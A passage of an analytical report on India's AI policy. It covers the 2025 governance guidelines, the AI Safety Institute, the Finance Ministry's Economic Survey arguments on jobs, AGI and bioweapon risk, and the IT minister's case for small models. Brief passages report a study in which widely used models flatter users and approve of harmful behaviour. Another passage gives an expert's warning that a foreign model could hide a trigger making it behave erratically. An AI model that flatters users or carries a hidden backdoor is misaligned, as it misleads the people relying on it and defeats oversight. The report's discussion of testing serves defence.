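The committee asked the right question but did not answer it. The next paragraph of the guidelines compares AI with earlier dual-use technologies and then discusses the need for balance. The committee comes closest to an answer much later, when it proposes simulation exercises, horizon-scanning and, in the long term, new laws to deal with "emerging risks and capabilities". These would be useful if AI overtook people at scientific research, but they would be equally normal in a plan for drones or digital currencies, so they do not show that the committee based any policy on the forecast.

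### The new bodies and the AI Safety Institute

The committee proposed an AI Governance Group, chaired by Sood's office, to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief the group on matters such as new AI capabilities. The guidelines give neither body the power to fine a company or block a model, and leave enforcement to the sector regulators. Their illustrative list of Governance Group members includes the home and foreign ministries but not the defence ministry or the Department of Biotechnology.

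The AI Safety Institute, already nine months old, would be responsible for testing. Its purpose had been unclear from the start. In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the upper house, asked whether it would be an adviser or a regulator and how the government would choose its members. MeitY's reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), answers neither question. It says only that the government had consulted academics, companies, civil society and international bodies about the institute's framework, scope and operation. It also covers India's place in a Stanford ranking, the tender for GPUs and 27 planned teaching labs.

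Vaishnaw announced the institute on 30 January 2025. NeGD's government record of the event, *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025), says the institute's purpose is to enable researchers and developers to produce tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety. In its hub-and-spoke structure, universities and companies join a central hub and take up projects under the safety part of the Mission, according to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025). The AI Knowledge Consortium's *Neural Network* (2025) called the hub "virtual". The eight university and company projects on bias, privacy and auditing were already under way by then, so at first the institute was mostly an existing grants programme under a new name.

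Official descriptions of the institute give no staff count or separate budget. The ministry's spending table, which Takshashila Institution reproduces, shows the whole Mission as a single line, and the institute's money presumably comes from the Mission's ₹20.46 crore for safety. Ravindran's committee asked the government to give the institute "adequate resources" and a dedicated secretariat, which suggests that it lacked both. It is also somewhat unclear whether the institute had been set up. The guidelines describe it as recently established, but the Press Information Bureau's February 2026 explainer lists it among the institutions that the guidelines recommend establishing.

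The committee wanted the AI Safety Institute to test AI systems for risk, draft standards, advise regulators, forecast AI's effects on areas such as privacy and labour, run training courses and promote tools for detecting bias. The institute would also represent India in the international network of safety institutes. According to Singh, ten countries and the European Union agreed to create that network at Seoul in May 2024, but India was not among them.

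Britain's AI Security Institute concentrates on the most capable models. Singh notes that it had tested five models by August 2024. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that the institute published technical guidance in October 2026 on gaps in the training and evaluation of frontier models. The Indian institute's remit is broader and does not single out frontier models or dangerous abilities for testing.

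There is no public sign that the Indian institute has tested a frontier model. In March 2026 the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) described it as building trust among stakeholders, with tools and frameworks still in development. That October the Hindustan Times opinion piece *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) argued as though India did not yet have such an institute.

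Ravindran, who had chaired the drafting committee, made a more telling complaint. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, he and Joshi (2026) praised the guidelines but wrote that India still needed experts "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect". The institute should have been employing such people. The Finance Ministry's economists have also called for a stronger institute.

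The IT ministry has been more active in using frontier models for defence. In July 2026 Krishnan said India was negotiating with the United States for access to Project Glasswing, in which the American developer Anthropic and other companies use an advanced model to find weaknesses in critical software. He estimated that India could do 60 to 70 per cent of its own testing with models it already had, according to IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026). The talks show concern about AI-enabled cyberattacks, but searching Indian systems for weaknesses is not a test of the model itself and would not reveal what else it could help an attacker do.

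### Do the guidelines restrict high-risk AI?

Critics say that voluntary measures leave the worst risks uncovered. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured, who works in AI testing and so has an interest in the answer, told Business Standard that India needed an independent regulator for frontier AI with the power to demand tests, investigate incidents, order fixes and delay the release of an unsafe model. Chetan Mangalwedhe, who runs TalentiFi-X, objected that India overwhelmingly uses models built elsewhere, so a blanket law would mainly burden firms that build on them. He would make rules binding now for uses such as hiring, credit and insurance, but keep rules for models voluntary until an Indian laboratory trains at frontier scale or a system causes widespread harm in India.

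Mangalwedhe is right that an Indian law would have little control over how a foreign laboratory trains its models, but India could still set conditions for offering those models to Indian customers. Waiting for widespread harm also has the same problem as the incident database.

On 19 December 2025, Jitin Prasada, the junior IT minister, gave the government's answer to a question in the upper house. His central claim became the title of the official release, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025). He also said that the guidelines rely on existing laws and introduce no new statutory mechanisms such as independent audits, appeals or oversight bodies. The risks he mentioned were bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency, which is close to Vaishnaw's list of April 2023. He did not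 mention loss of control or cyberattacks, though the guidelines include both.

The text supports the critics. It does not ban the deployment of any kind of system, and it does not define "high-risk", because the committee left risk classification for later. The nearest passage says that high-risk applications in sectors such as health or finance "may require additional safeguards". The text also advises regulators to avoid mandatory approvals and licences unless they judge them necessary.

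Prasada's claim is defensible in a narrow sense. A bank in India can't deploy whatever AI it likes, because the Reserve Bank has rules on technology risk, and CERT-In's reporting duties apply well beyond banking. But those restrictions come from other laws and would apply without the guidelines. The guidelines add no duty to test frontier models for dangerous abilities before release, and they give nobody the authority to stop a release.

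The committee expected some voluntary measures to become mandatory as the industry matured. Vaishnaw went further in October 2026, when he promised a consultation paper on regulation within a month. He called safety the paper's most important point, though he focused on the danger of deepfakes and said that industry should take primary responsibility for managing the risks (IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026)). By 23 October he was saying that AI's risks now justified a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). The paper did not appear on time. On 6 December Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in the most advanced models.

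## The government's economists on AGI claims, jobs and dangerous capabilities

The Finance Ministry's economists wrote about AI at length in two successive Economic Surveys. They made the fullest official argument against competing to build frontier models. Unlike the governance guidelines, they also discussed AI-assisted bioweapons.

### What the economists took from Sam Altman

*Labour in the AI Era*, the chapter on AI and jobs in the January 2025 Economic Survey 2024-25, opens by reporting that OpenAI founder Sam Altman expected to have office-ready "AI workers" by the end of that year. The source is an essay Altman had posted on his blog earlier in January.

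The economists opened their chapter with a forecast from Altman (2025), in *Reflections*, that the first AI agents might join the workforce in 2025 and change what companies produce. Much later they cited his remark that putting great tools in people's hands leads to widely shared benefits, as evidence that leading AI companies want to assist human decision-makers. Both statements come from a three-sentence paragraph. The economists left out its first sentence, in which Altman wrote that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". They also left out the next paragraph, in which he said OpenAI was starting to aim beyond AGI at superintelligence.

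The economists left out the claim about AGI and altered the forecast they did use. Altman wrote that we "may see" agents, but they reported this as an expectation, which made the prediction about jobs firmer than his. They also put "AI workers" in quotation marks, though the phrase is not in the essay.

There were decent reasons to ignore that claim. Altman runs a company that needs investors, and VentureBeat (2025) pointed out that his essay gave no date for AGI. But he had the same interest in promoting agents, and the economists gave his forecast about them the most prominent place in the chapter.

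The omission matters more for the passage about tools. McKay's *OpenAI Says it Knows how to Build AGI* gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans in most economically valuable work". A company with that goal is not mainly trying to supplement human decisions.

The chapter itself uses the term AGI only in the name of a test, ARC-AGI, which the economists cited to show how much OpenAI's o3 model cost to run. But its first two paragraphs allude to AGI. The first says that in a few years machines will be able to do tasks that people mostly do today, and the second describes an expected trend of AI outperforming people at critical decisions in healthcare and criminal justice.

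The rest of the chapter is more sceptical. In a box meant to demystify AI, the economists compared chatbots to autocomplete and wrote that developers must explicitly code any further ability into them. That was already wrong in January 2025, because models pick up many abilities in training that nobody programmed. The economists also wrote that the field was far from a model that could produce original, publishable research. This was defensible at the time, but AI was producing such research by 2026.

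### Unlikely disasters and slow adoption

In the 2025 chapter, the economists concluded that policymakers should take enormous consequences seriously "no matter how low the probability is", and they preferred to prepare too much rather than too little. They did not know how many workers AI would displace, or when. But India needed about 7.85 million new jobs a year outside farming until 2030, and many of its IT workers did routine work that is easy to automate. Consumer spending drives the economy, so workers who lost their jobs and bought less would put other people's jobs at risk.

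Taken literally, that would require the government to prepare for every imaginable catastrophe. A workable version compares the cost of a precaution with the damage it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that damage. If a disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as the precaution that averts it, the precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of the disaster exceeds one in 1,000.

Even in this weaker form, the rule conflicts with the IT ministry's later guidelines, which rely on evidence of past harm, and it is much better suited to AGI or an engineered pandemic. But the economists applied it only to employment.

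The economists then argued that India had time to prepare. AI would be widely adopted only once it was practical, reliable and cheaper to run, and had the infrastructure to support it. Earlier technologies had taken decades to meet such conditions. The economists cited Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who judged that language models were not yet reliable enough to be successful products. From this, the economists inferred that people would have to oversee the models for some time. In the meantime, India could build institutions to retrain workers, support those who lost their jobs and monitor the technology.

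The history is sound, but the argument relies too much on adoption within India. Indian outsourcing firms sell to clients abroad, so a New York bank that replaces a support contract with software removes jobs in Bengaluru even if Indian companies adopt AI slowly. Automating customer support also needs little new infrastructure, and the economists themselves cited a report that the payments company PhonePe had cut 60 per cent of its support staff. AGI would weaken the argument further, because systems that could do an engineer's work could also do much of the work of installing AI.

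A similar problem affects their estimates of which industries could gain jobs from automation. When AI lets each worker produce more, prices can fall and customers buy more. If sales grow faster than output per worker, the industry needs more people. The economists used Indian data from 1994 to 2023 to estimate how strongly demand responds to price (its elasticity). If companies passed on all their savings through lower prices, employment would change by roughly the elasticity minus one, multiplied by the rise in productivity.

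| Service industry | Estimated elasticity | Change in jobs if productivity rises 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 1.86 | +8.6% |
| Health and social work | 1.30 | +3.0% |
| Retail and wholesale | 1.20 | +2.0% |
| Business services, including IT | 1.08 | +0.8% |
| Education | 0.77 | −2.3% |
| Post and telecoms | 0.32 | −6.8% |

The last column applies that formula to the elasticities in Economic Survey 2024-25. The result for business services, which include the outsourcing firms, is close to zero, and the economists warned that call centres could do worse than the average. The method also assumes that extra sales require extra workers. If AI can do the additional work, demand can grow without adding jobs.

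### The case against building frontier models

Sitharaman laid the next Survey, for 2025-26, before Parliament on 29 January 2026, according to the PRS summary *Economic Survey 2025-26* (Bhanote, 2026). The Survey's AI chapter, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, recommends small models for particular uses, an approach the IT minister also favoured. The Week's *Economic Survey 2025–26* (2026) summed up the advice as skipping the global race. The chapter does not mention AGI, general intelligence or superintelligence.

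The government's economists argued against pursuing frontier AI because of four constraints. One was a lack of capital, since public money is scarce and private companies have invested little in basic AI research. The economists also doubted that American spending was sustainable, citing a report that technology groups had moved $120 billion of data-centre debt off their balance sheets.

Chips were scarce as well. The economists reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy 40 per cent of the world's memory chip supply.

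The government's economists were more worried about water than electricity, though both were scarce. They said an AI data centre can use up to two million litres of water a day. Data centres can also destabilise a power grid. In July 2024, demand from a group of data centres in Northern Virginia fell by 1,500 megawatts at once, and the region narrowly avoided a blackout.

Finally, export controls restrict the most advanced processors, so India might be unable to buy what it needs even if it had the money. The controls make a frontier model harder to build, but they also give India a reason to build one, since a government that can withhold chips may also withhold models. The economists warned that relying on foreign AI could limit India's diplomatic choices.

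These constraints are strong evidence that a frontier model would cost India a great deal. They don't show how much India would lose by going without one, which depends on how capable the best models become. If the best models stay somewhat better than small ones, the economists' advice is sound. If they can do most intellectual work, a country without them could fall far behind, a possibility the economists did not consider. Their advice might still be right in that case, because India can't train a frontier model on chips it doesn't have. But India would then need a plan for securing access to other countries' systems, and small models running on phones would not be an adequate substitute.

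The strategy also depends on frontier models more than it seems to. Developers often train small models on the output of large ones, and the economists wanted India to build on open models (those anyone can download), which they said were close to the best closed ones. Both approaches still require someone to pay for training large models. In a footnote, the economists accepted that India's own frontier projects would produce knowledge useful to people building small models.

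### The simulation of GPU shortages

The economists built an agent-based model to find out what would hold back Indian data centres. It simulates many separate operators, whose decisions affect one another, over 40 quarters. An operator needs finance, GPUs and a grid connection before it can expand. Electricity starts at ₹8 a unit, and new grid capacity takes 12 quarters to arrive.

| Scenario | Main assumptions | What operators wait for |
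|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Indian demand grows 24% a year; India accounts for 4% of global GPU demand; investors want a 15% return | Finance for a short time, then GPUs for most of the decade |
| High foreign demand | Foreign demand grows almost twice as fast | Finance for much longer, because GPUs cost more, and then GPUs |
| High Indian demand, easy finance | Indian demand grows 32% a year; India's share is 6%; investors want 10% | Finance for two quarters less than in the baseline, then GPUs |

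The grid causes only occasional delays. Cheap finance lets operators join the queue for GPUs sooner but does not shorten the wait, so the economists concluded that subsidies alone would not be enough. They described the exercise as a stress test rather than a forecast.

The GPU shortage is largely an assumption of the model. Operators have only a certain chance of obtaining GPUs and face a minimum wait, and no scenario eases supply. The simulation therefore can't be used to predict whether India will run short of GPUs, but it does show that money will not solve a shortage if supply is tight.

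In October 2026, by contrast, officials complained that too few users wanted the Mission's subsidised GPUs. This is consistent with the simulation, which assumed strong commercial demand for data centres, because the Mission mainly serves start-ups and researchers. Their low demand suggests that access to hardware was not their main obstacle.

### Evidence on jobs from the United States

The economists also looked for signs that AI was already changing employment, and chose the United States because its office workers were closest to the technology. They studied non-supervisory staff in professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025. Their statistical model predicts employment from its past values and from wages, prices, interest rates and national output. They added an indicator for the months after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, and a second term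 that multiplies this indicator by output, to test whether employment responded differently to economic growth in those months.

Employment in these industries rose less with output than it had before. The long-run coefficient on the second term was −0.938, with a standard error of 0.154. In the rest of the private sector it was about −0.008, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The economists described this as a structural change but did not claim that AI had caused it. They were right to be cautious, because many technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back from late 2022. Those cuts fell on the same industries, so comparing them with the rest of the economy can't separate the effect of AI from that of the earlier overhiring.

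The economists were less careful with the indicator itself. They took its long-run coefficient of +9.409 as a sign that companies were hiring people to install and manage the new tools. But on its own the coefficient describes a month in which the output variable is zero, which never happens. The two terms cancel out when that variable is about 10.03. If the economists used the logarithm of GDP in billions of dollars, as is common, that is about $22.7 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy in 2023 after adjusting for inflation. On that reading, employment at that level of output was unchanged overall but less closely tied to growth.

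### A paper about AGI, without the term

The 2026 chapter comes closest to discussing AGI in a box on the value of human work. The economists mention the "grim view" of "Restrepo (2025)", in which AI steadily erodes the value of mental labour. They call this a low-probability, high-impact event and describe a future they consider more likely. They do not give the paper's title, but it is evidently one by the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, subtitled "Work and Growth in the AGI World".

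Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes AGI rather than predicting it, and works out what would happen to wages. He defines AGI as technology that makes it possible to do all economically valuable work with computing power. No one would then pay a worker more than it would cost to run a machine that does the same job. Let *H* be the computing power needed to reproduce all human work and *Q* the computing power the economy has. Workers' share of national income then cannot exceed *H*/(*H* + *Q*). If *Q* is nine times *H*, the limit is 10 per cent. As *Q* keeps growing, the share falls towards zero.

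This is bad for workers' share of income but not for their wages, which Restrepo expects to be higher on average than before AGI. Fortune (2026) emphasised another of his results, that people may keep doing much of today's work because it is not important enough to be worth the computing power.

The economists called this future improbable, which was an opinion on AGI even though they didn't use the term. They gave no probability estimate and no reason. Under the previous year's rule, they would have had to plan for it even if it was unlikely, but in the box they went on to advise workers to read widely and deepen their expertise. They compared AI to a powerful ship that still needs a knowledgeable captain.

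Other parts of the chapter are less reassuring. In a passage on education, the economists describe, in the present tense, "a world where AI is outperforming entry-level, educated workers". They also say regulation should ensure that AI "serves humanity, rather than supplants it". Both statements count as allusions to AGI because neither would be equally true of electricity.

The government's economists proposed an AI Economic Council that would classify uses of AI as "deploy now", "pilot" or "defer", partly according to whether the labour market could cope. Governments don't usually set up a body to slow the spread of a helpful office tool, so this proposal comes closer than anything else in the two chapters to a policy based on the arrival of very capable AI. But the council could influence only how Indian organisations use AI, and foreign clients could still automate the work they now send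 to India.

### Bioweapons and company safety tests

The economists introduced their section on safety with the words "Lastly, and most importantly". They compared AI to nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, which need institutions to restrain as well as promote them. In a footnote, they mentioned calls by Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, for independent bodies to evaluate AI safety. They recommended one of his talks for showing how serious the subject is and mentioned his non-profit, LawZero, but did not describe the dangers he had in mind.

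The economists' concern about bioweapons involved CRISPR, a tool for editing DNA. They considered the cheap CRISPR kits available to hobbyists a low risk by themselves, but saw a danger in combining them with AI models that can generate genetic sequences and guide someone through the editing. A motivated person with enough computing power and no formal training could then, in principle, engineer a pathogen.

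This is a frontier risk, and the economists described it more plainly than the IT ministry's guidelines describe any severe risk. But they cited no evidence for it, and they went too far when they wrote that expertise no longer determines who can misuse biology. Advice from a model does not supply practical laboratory skill, and a kit for simple experiments provides far less than a weapon requires. The economists also made the more defensible claim that AI reduces the expertise required, which is enough to justify testing the models.

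The government's economists overlooked a conflict between controlling dangerous capabilities and their own strategy, which was for India to build on open-weight models. Developers of these models publish the numbers that make them work, so anyone who downloads a model can try to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. The economists listed poor quality control and fragmentation as the drawbacks of open models, but did not mention misuse.

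The economists also criticised AI companies' own safety tests. Citing AI Lab Watch, an independent group, Economic Survey 2025-26 says that large companies obscure their methods, hide their reasoning and interpret their results dubiously. It adds that the companies claim to have safeguards without giving the public any evidence of them. The economists called the publication of test results "non-negotiable", a much firmer position than the IT ministry's preference for voluntary measures. They did not say how India would make a foreign company comply, but their proposals on data suggest one way. Companies would have to follow transparency rules to get access to government contracts and public datasets, and the government could add safety tests to those rules.

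The economists' other example of risk was flattery. They said a study by Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that widely used models approve of users' behaviour far more often than people do, even when the behaviour is harmful. Users become less willing to repair their relationships, but they also trust these models more, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flaw. Weak models can flatter users too, so this is not a frontier risk, but the example shows that the economists did not expect companies to fix every problem unprompted.

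They wanted regular red-teaming for such cases, with testers deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. They recommended working with Britain's AI Security Institute, which already had methods for testing misuse, and drawing on the risk framework of America's National Institute of Standards and Technology. India's AI Safety Institute could evaluate high-risk models jointly with its British or American counterparts and share their computing power, which would be a sensible start for a small institute. The economists did not say what India would offer in return, but India could test whether safeguards that work in English also work in Hindi or Tamil.

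They also proposed strict limits on uses such as predictive policing, facial recognition and software that infers emotions. Their list, which they described as illustrative, does not include help with making pathogens.

The section ends with another work by Narayanan and Kapoor, their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. The economists cited its recommendations in support of strong protection for whistleblowers, arguing that only insiders would know about some dangerous uses. An Indian whistleblower law would help most in India's own companies, because the people who know most about frontier models work mainly for foreign laboratories, where it would protect few of them.

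The safety section does not discuss loss of control or cyberattacks, which the IT ministry's guidelines cover. An official who wanted the government's view of all three dangers would have needed documents from two ministries.

### Risks from models India does not build

One could argue that a country without frontier laboratories can leave these risks to others. India would have no frontier training to inspect, its few specialists could focus on local problems, and British and American institutes would test the leading models anyway.

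This justifies spending less on supervising training, but few other savings. A pathogen designed with an American or Chinese model would be just as dangerous to people in India as one designed with an Indian model. A country that buys access to a model also can't examine it directly, as its builder can, and depends on what the seller reveals. The economists had just complained that sellers reveal very little, so if anything a buyer needs independent tests more than a builder does.

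The economists called passive consumption "the riskiest position of all". In their conclusion, they wrote that questions of safety "cannot be deferred" and that safety measures must develop alongside the use of AI.

The economists' timetable is harder to reconcile with this. The first phase is for experiments and for setting up institutions already announced. The AI Safety Institute starts structured testing, red-teaming and international cooperation only in the medium term, once the early experiments have produced evidence. Indians were already using foreign frontier models in January 2026, so testing would start after the risk it was meant to detect had already arrived.

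### NITI Aayog's growth forecast

NITI Aayog's September 2025 report does not mention AGI either. It estimates that wider use of AI could add $500–600 billion to India's GDP by 2035, based on an analysis of about 850 occupations and 2,100 work activities. The estimate uses a model from the consultancy McKinsey that projects when technology could match or exceed the best quarter of human workers at particular tasks. A system that met this demanding standard for most intellectual tasks would be AGI by most definitions.

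The estimate then assumes that workers displaced by AI find other jobs in the same sector, where they are as productive as before or up to 20 per cent less productive. Much of the projected growth comes from their output in these new jobs. The report warns that displaced workers will need help, but its headline figure includes no scenario in which they stay unemployed.

A footnote cites an article from the research organisation Forethought, *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* The title refers to the possibility of AI taking over AI research and improving itself very quickly. NITI Aayog used the article only for an estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every 15 to 18 months. As the Survey's economists did with Altman and Restrepo, it took a narrower point from a source about far more capable AI.

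The report also called for India to sequence more than ten million genomes by 2035 to support AI in drug discovery. Its list of risks for the pharmaceutical industry includes slow approvals, a shortage of GPUs and uncertain patent rights, but not misuse. Four months later, the Finance Ministry's economists warned that models able to generate genetic sequences could help someone engineer a pathogen.

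## The IT ministry's case for small models and wide use

At the World Economic Forum in Davos, the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India hardly needed large models. His argument was bolder than that of the Finance Ministry's economists, who recommended small models nine days later, mainly because India could not afford large ones.

He spoke on 20 January 2026, on a panel with International Monetary Fund (IMF) head Kristalina Georgieva, Microsoft president Brad Smith and Saudi investment minister Khalid Al-Falih. Ian Bremmer, president of the consultancy Eurasia Group, moderated. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *AI Power Play, No Referees* (2026), none of them mentioned AGI.

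### The argument at Davos

Bremmer asked how far India could chart its own course, whatever the Americans and Chinese did. Vaishnaw answered that companies earn a return on AI by using it, not by creating very large models. He said India's IT firms would study how a client works and build applications to suit, and that India would probably become the world's biggest supplier of that service. He also said that models with 20 billion or 50 billion parameters could do 95 per cent of the work, and that India already had "a bouquet of such models" in use in several sectors.

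He then applied this to geopolitics. He did not think that having a very large model gave a country power over others, because India could carry on with its own models if that country switched it off. He added that the companies building such models might even go bankrupt.

The 95 per cent figure alone doesn't support this conclusion. India's models must also be as good as foreign ones of the same size, since otherwise the figure applies only to foreign models. India must be able to do without the other 5 per cent of the work. The proportion must also hold for years, because a country can't build a domestic industry in a few months.

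S. Krishnan, the ministry's secretary, gave a more modest reason shortly before the February summit. He told The Hindu, in an interview reproduced in LexisNexis' *Major opportunities for AI in jobs and governance* (2026), that India had to work "a little frugally given the kind of resources we have". This is close to the economists' argument, and it is easier to defend than the minister's because it can be right even if small models are much less useful than large ones.

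### Parameters and hardware

A model's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. Having more of them lets a model store more knowledge and more complicated patterns, but takes more memory. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with 50 billion parameters needs about 100 gigabytes. Storing them less precisely, in one byte each, reduces that to 50 gigabytes, which fits on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Vaishnaw was right that one GPU can run a 50-billion-parameter model, though a service with millions of users would need many GPUs running copies of it.

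He also said that a 30-billion-parameter model needs no GPU. At half a byte per parameter, such a model takes up 15 gigabytes, which a good laptop can hold. With the standard design, the laptop has to read every parameter for each word or part of a word the model produces, so a laptop that reads 100 gigabytes a second would produce only six or seven of them a second. That is bearable for one person but too slow for a busy call centre. Newer designs use only some of their parameters at each step and run much faster.

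Vaishnaw told the panel that the 30-billion-parameter model was good enough for 80 per cent of the work. By his figures, going from 30 billion parameters to 50 billion reduces the work a model can't do from 20 per cent to 5 per cent. He was using round numbers in a live discussion, but on those numbers size still seems to matter.

His ministry was also supporting larger models. News On AIR's *Future of AI will be shaped by smaller, efficient models* (2026) reported that he said in an interview at Davos that the Mission's 12 models would have between 50 billion and 120 billion parameters. Nearly all of that range is above the sizes he had recommended to the panel. Two weeks later, according to a government explainer, one of the model builders, BharatGen, was working on models of up to trillions of parameters. Funding both kinds is a reasonable precaution if nobody knows which will prove more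 useful, but it makes little sense if small models really can do nearly everything.

### Five layers and India's rank

Vaishnaw argued that India belonged in the first group of AI nations because it was working on all five layers of AI. The Press Information Bureau described what this involved in *India AI Stack* (2026), the explainer that mentioned BharatGen.

| Layer | What it includes | India's position, according to the government |
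|---|---|---|
| Applications | Services such as crop advice, diagnosis and translation | Use across farming, health, schools and courts |
| Models | The trained systems behind the services | 12 models under the Mission |
| Chips | Processors for training and running models | 38,000 GPUs to rent; 10 approved semiconductor projects |
| Infrastructure | Data centres and networks | About 3% of the world's data-centre capacity |
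| Energy | Electricity for the data centres | 509.7 gigawatts of capacity, over half from non-fossil sources |

The list is a useful reminder that a model needs electricity and users, but it doesn't establish a country's rank. A country can work on a layer without being good at it, and every large economy has an energy layer. Chips are the weakest point. Krishnan told The Hindu that India's semiconductor programme was "not at the leading edge", and most of the GPUs in the Mission's first round came from Nvidia. Vaishnaw's answer was that ordinary processors and the growing variety of specialised chips would free countries from dependence on any single supplier. That is plausible for running small models but not for training large ones.

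News reports such as Outlook Business' *IT Minister Vaishnaw Rebuttles IMF's 'Second-Tier' AI Country Remark on India* (2026) turned the exchange over India's rank into a quarrel with the IMF. Georgieva had begun the discussion by describing an IMF index of how ready countries are for AI, which covers infrastructure, skills, the spread of AI through the economy, and regulation and ethics. She also divided countries, half in jest, into those that make AI happen, those that watch it happen and those that wonder what is happening. She did not assign India to any group, though she named it among the emerging economies that did comparatively well.

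NDTV's *Davos 2026* (2026) correctly reported that it was Bremmer who told Vaishnaw that India was "clearly in the second grouping". Vaishnaw replied that he did not know the IMF's criteria, but that Stanford placed India third for AI penetration and preparedness and second for talent. Georgieva later pointed out that she had not put India or Saudi Arabia in the second category, and Bremmer joked about participation prizes. The ministry's web page on the event, Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026), kept the minister's version as its headline.

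Vaishnaw was disputing the IMF, although its view of AI was close to his own. Georgieva said that AI was "not so relevant" unless it changed the economy, as Vaishnaw also argued. The United States, Denmark and Singapore top the IMF's index, ahead of China, because it measures readiness to use AI more than the ability to invent it. Bremmer was sorting countries by who makes the leading models, and by that standard nearly every country except the United States and China was in the second group or below.

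### Where the 95 per cent came from

Vaishnaw gave the panel no source for the 95 per cent figure, and he does not seem to have given one later. His wording also varied between occasions. The versions below come from Digital Watch's transcript, News On AIR, Millennium Post's *In a multi-test series, this is just the 1st innings* (2026) and edited excerpts from his summit remarks, *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Union Minister of Electronics and Information Technology* (2026).

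| Occasion in 2026 | The claim | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Davos panel, 20 January | Models of 20–50 billion parameters can do 95% | "The work", then the work India needs to do |
| Davos interview, reported 21 January | Small models already handle nearly 95% | AI work worldwide |
| New Delhi briefing, 30 January | Models that run on laptops can solve most; no figure | Problems of large companies |
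| New Delhi summit, February | Smaller, focused models can address more than 90% | Uses of AI |

Vaishnaw came closest to citing a source at the briefing, where he attributed his view to global experts he had met at Davos. Millennium Post's account doesn't name the experts or attribute any number to them. He had made a similar appeal to "the latest thought process in the technical world" the previous September, when, according to Republic World (2025), he said that India would need 1,000 small models for specific problems.

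Reporters repeated both forms of the claim. Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung* (2026) quoted him as saying that small models *can* address nearly 95 per cent of uses, while an unsigned summary by Voguestock (2026) said they already handle nearly 95 per cent of workloads. Researchers could test the first claim by grading small models on a fair sample of tasks, but they would need data on how people use AI to test the second.

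The claim about current use also depends heavily on what counts as one piece of work. If every email that a spam filter checks counts, small models were doing far more than 95 per cent of AI work before ChatGPT existed. If the measure is money spent on chatbots and coding tools, their share would be much lower. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a paper by Nvidia researchers, argues that companies were wasting money by giving large models jobs that small ones could handle, according to ThePrint's *Do countries need to look at an 'F-minus' strategy* (2026). That supports the minister's view of what small models can do, but it counts against his claim about how much they are already used.

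### What small models can do

Small models work best when the job has clear limits. ThePrint reports that they can sometimes beat models ten times their size at tasks such as translation, answering citizens' questions about public services and sorting patients by urgency. A model trained on Indian tax law could suit the Income Tax department better than a general one. Companies have found the same. A sales team's chatbot does not need "the breadth of human knowledge", according to *Why AI is thinking small* (2026) in Shaastra, a magazine published by IIT Madras. Shaastra defines small models as those with fewer than 40 billion parameters, so the upper end of Vaishnaw's range would not qualify.

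Prachetas Bhatnagar of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation in London, told ThePrint that governments should work out the minimum ability each task needs, then choose a model based on cost, reliability and language. This is a better guide to policy than one percentage for the whole country, because governments would have to check whether a small model is good enough for each task.

Small models aren't enough for some tasks. Manindra Agrawal, the director of IIT Kanpur, told ThePrint that they can't find security weaknesses in computer systems. In July 2026, Krishnan estimated that India could do 60 to 70 per cent of its own security testing with the models it had, which is well short of 95 per cent. A country can't easily go without this testing, since an attacker with a better model will find the flaws that the defender missed.

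Small models can also struggle as AI agents, which carry out a series of steps for the user, because one hard step can stop a whole job. Suppose a small model can do 95 per cent of the steps in an office's work, and the hard steps are scattered at random. The chance that a 20-step job contains no hard step is about 36 per cent (0.95 to the power of 20), so the model would get stuck in nearly two-thirds of such jobs. The Nvidia researchers would have a small model do the routine steps and a large one take over when necessary. That would save a great deal of money, but an Indian company would still need access to the large model.

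In June 2026, according to Shaastra, the United States ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models, which started a debate in India about building its own models. This was nearly the case Vaishnaw had imagined at Davos. His answer works for a sales chatbot, which a company can move to another model, but not for security testing, and by July his ministry was seeking access to Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

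Smith had taken the danger more seriously in January. When a columnist in the audience asked about countries using technology as a weapon, he said one of the two most important issues was whether somebody might turn off the technology a government runs on. He wanted international agreements to rule that out.

India's own models were also slow to reach users. On 21 January Vaishnaw said that within a year India should be able to do most of its AI work on them, according to Business Today's *Davos 2026* (2026). In August Agrawal told ThePrint that India's small models were still in pilot projects. By November the government was considering asking sectors such as defence and aerospace to favour Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). It had good reason to consider this, because outsiders don't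 know what went into a foreign model's training, and Agrawal warned that such a model could contain a hidden trigger that makes it behave erratically. But a defence ministry that gives up the best models also gives up their ability to find flaws, and the 95 per cent figure doesn't measure how much that loss would matter.

### Why today's tasks say little about later models

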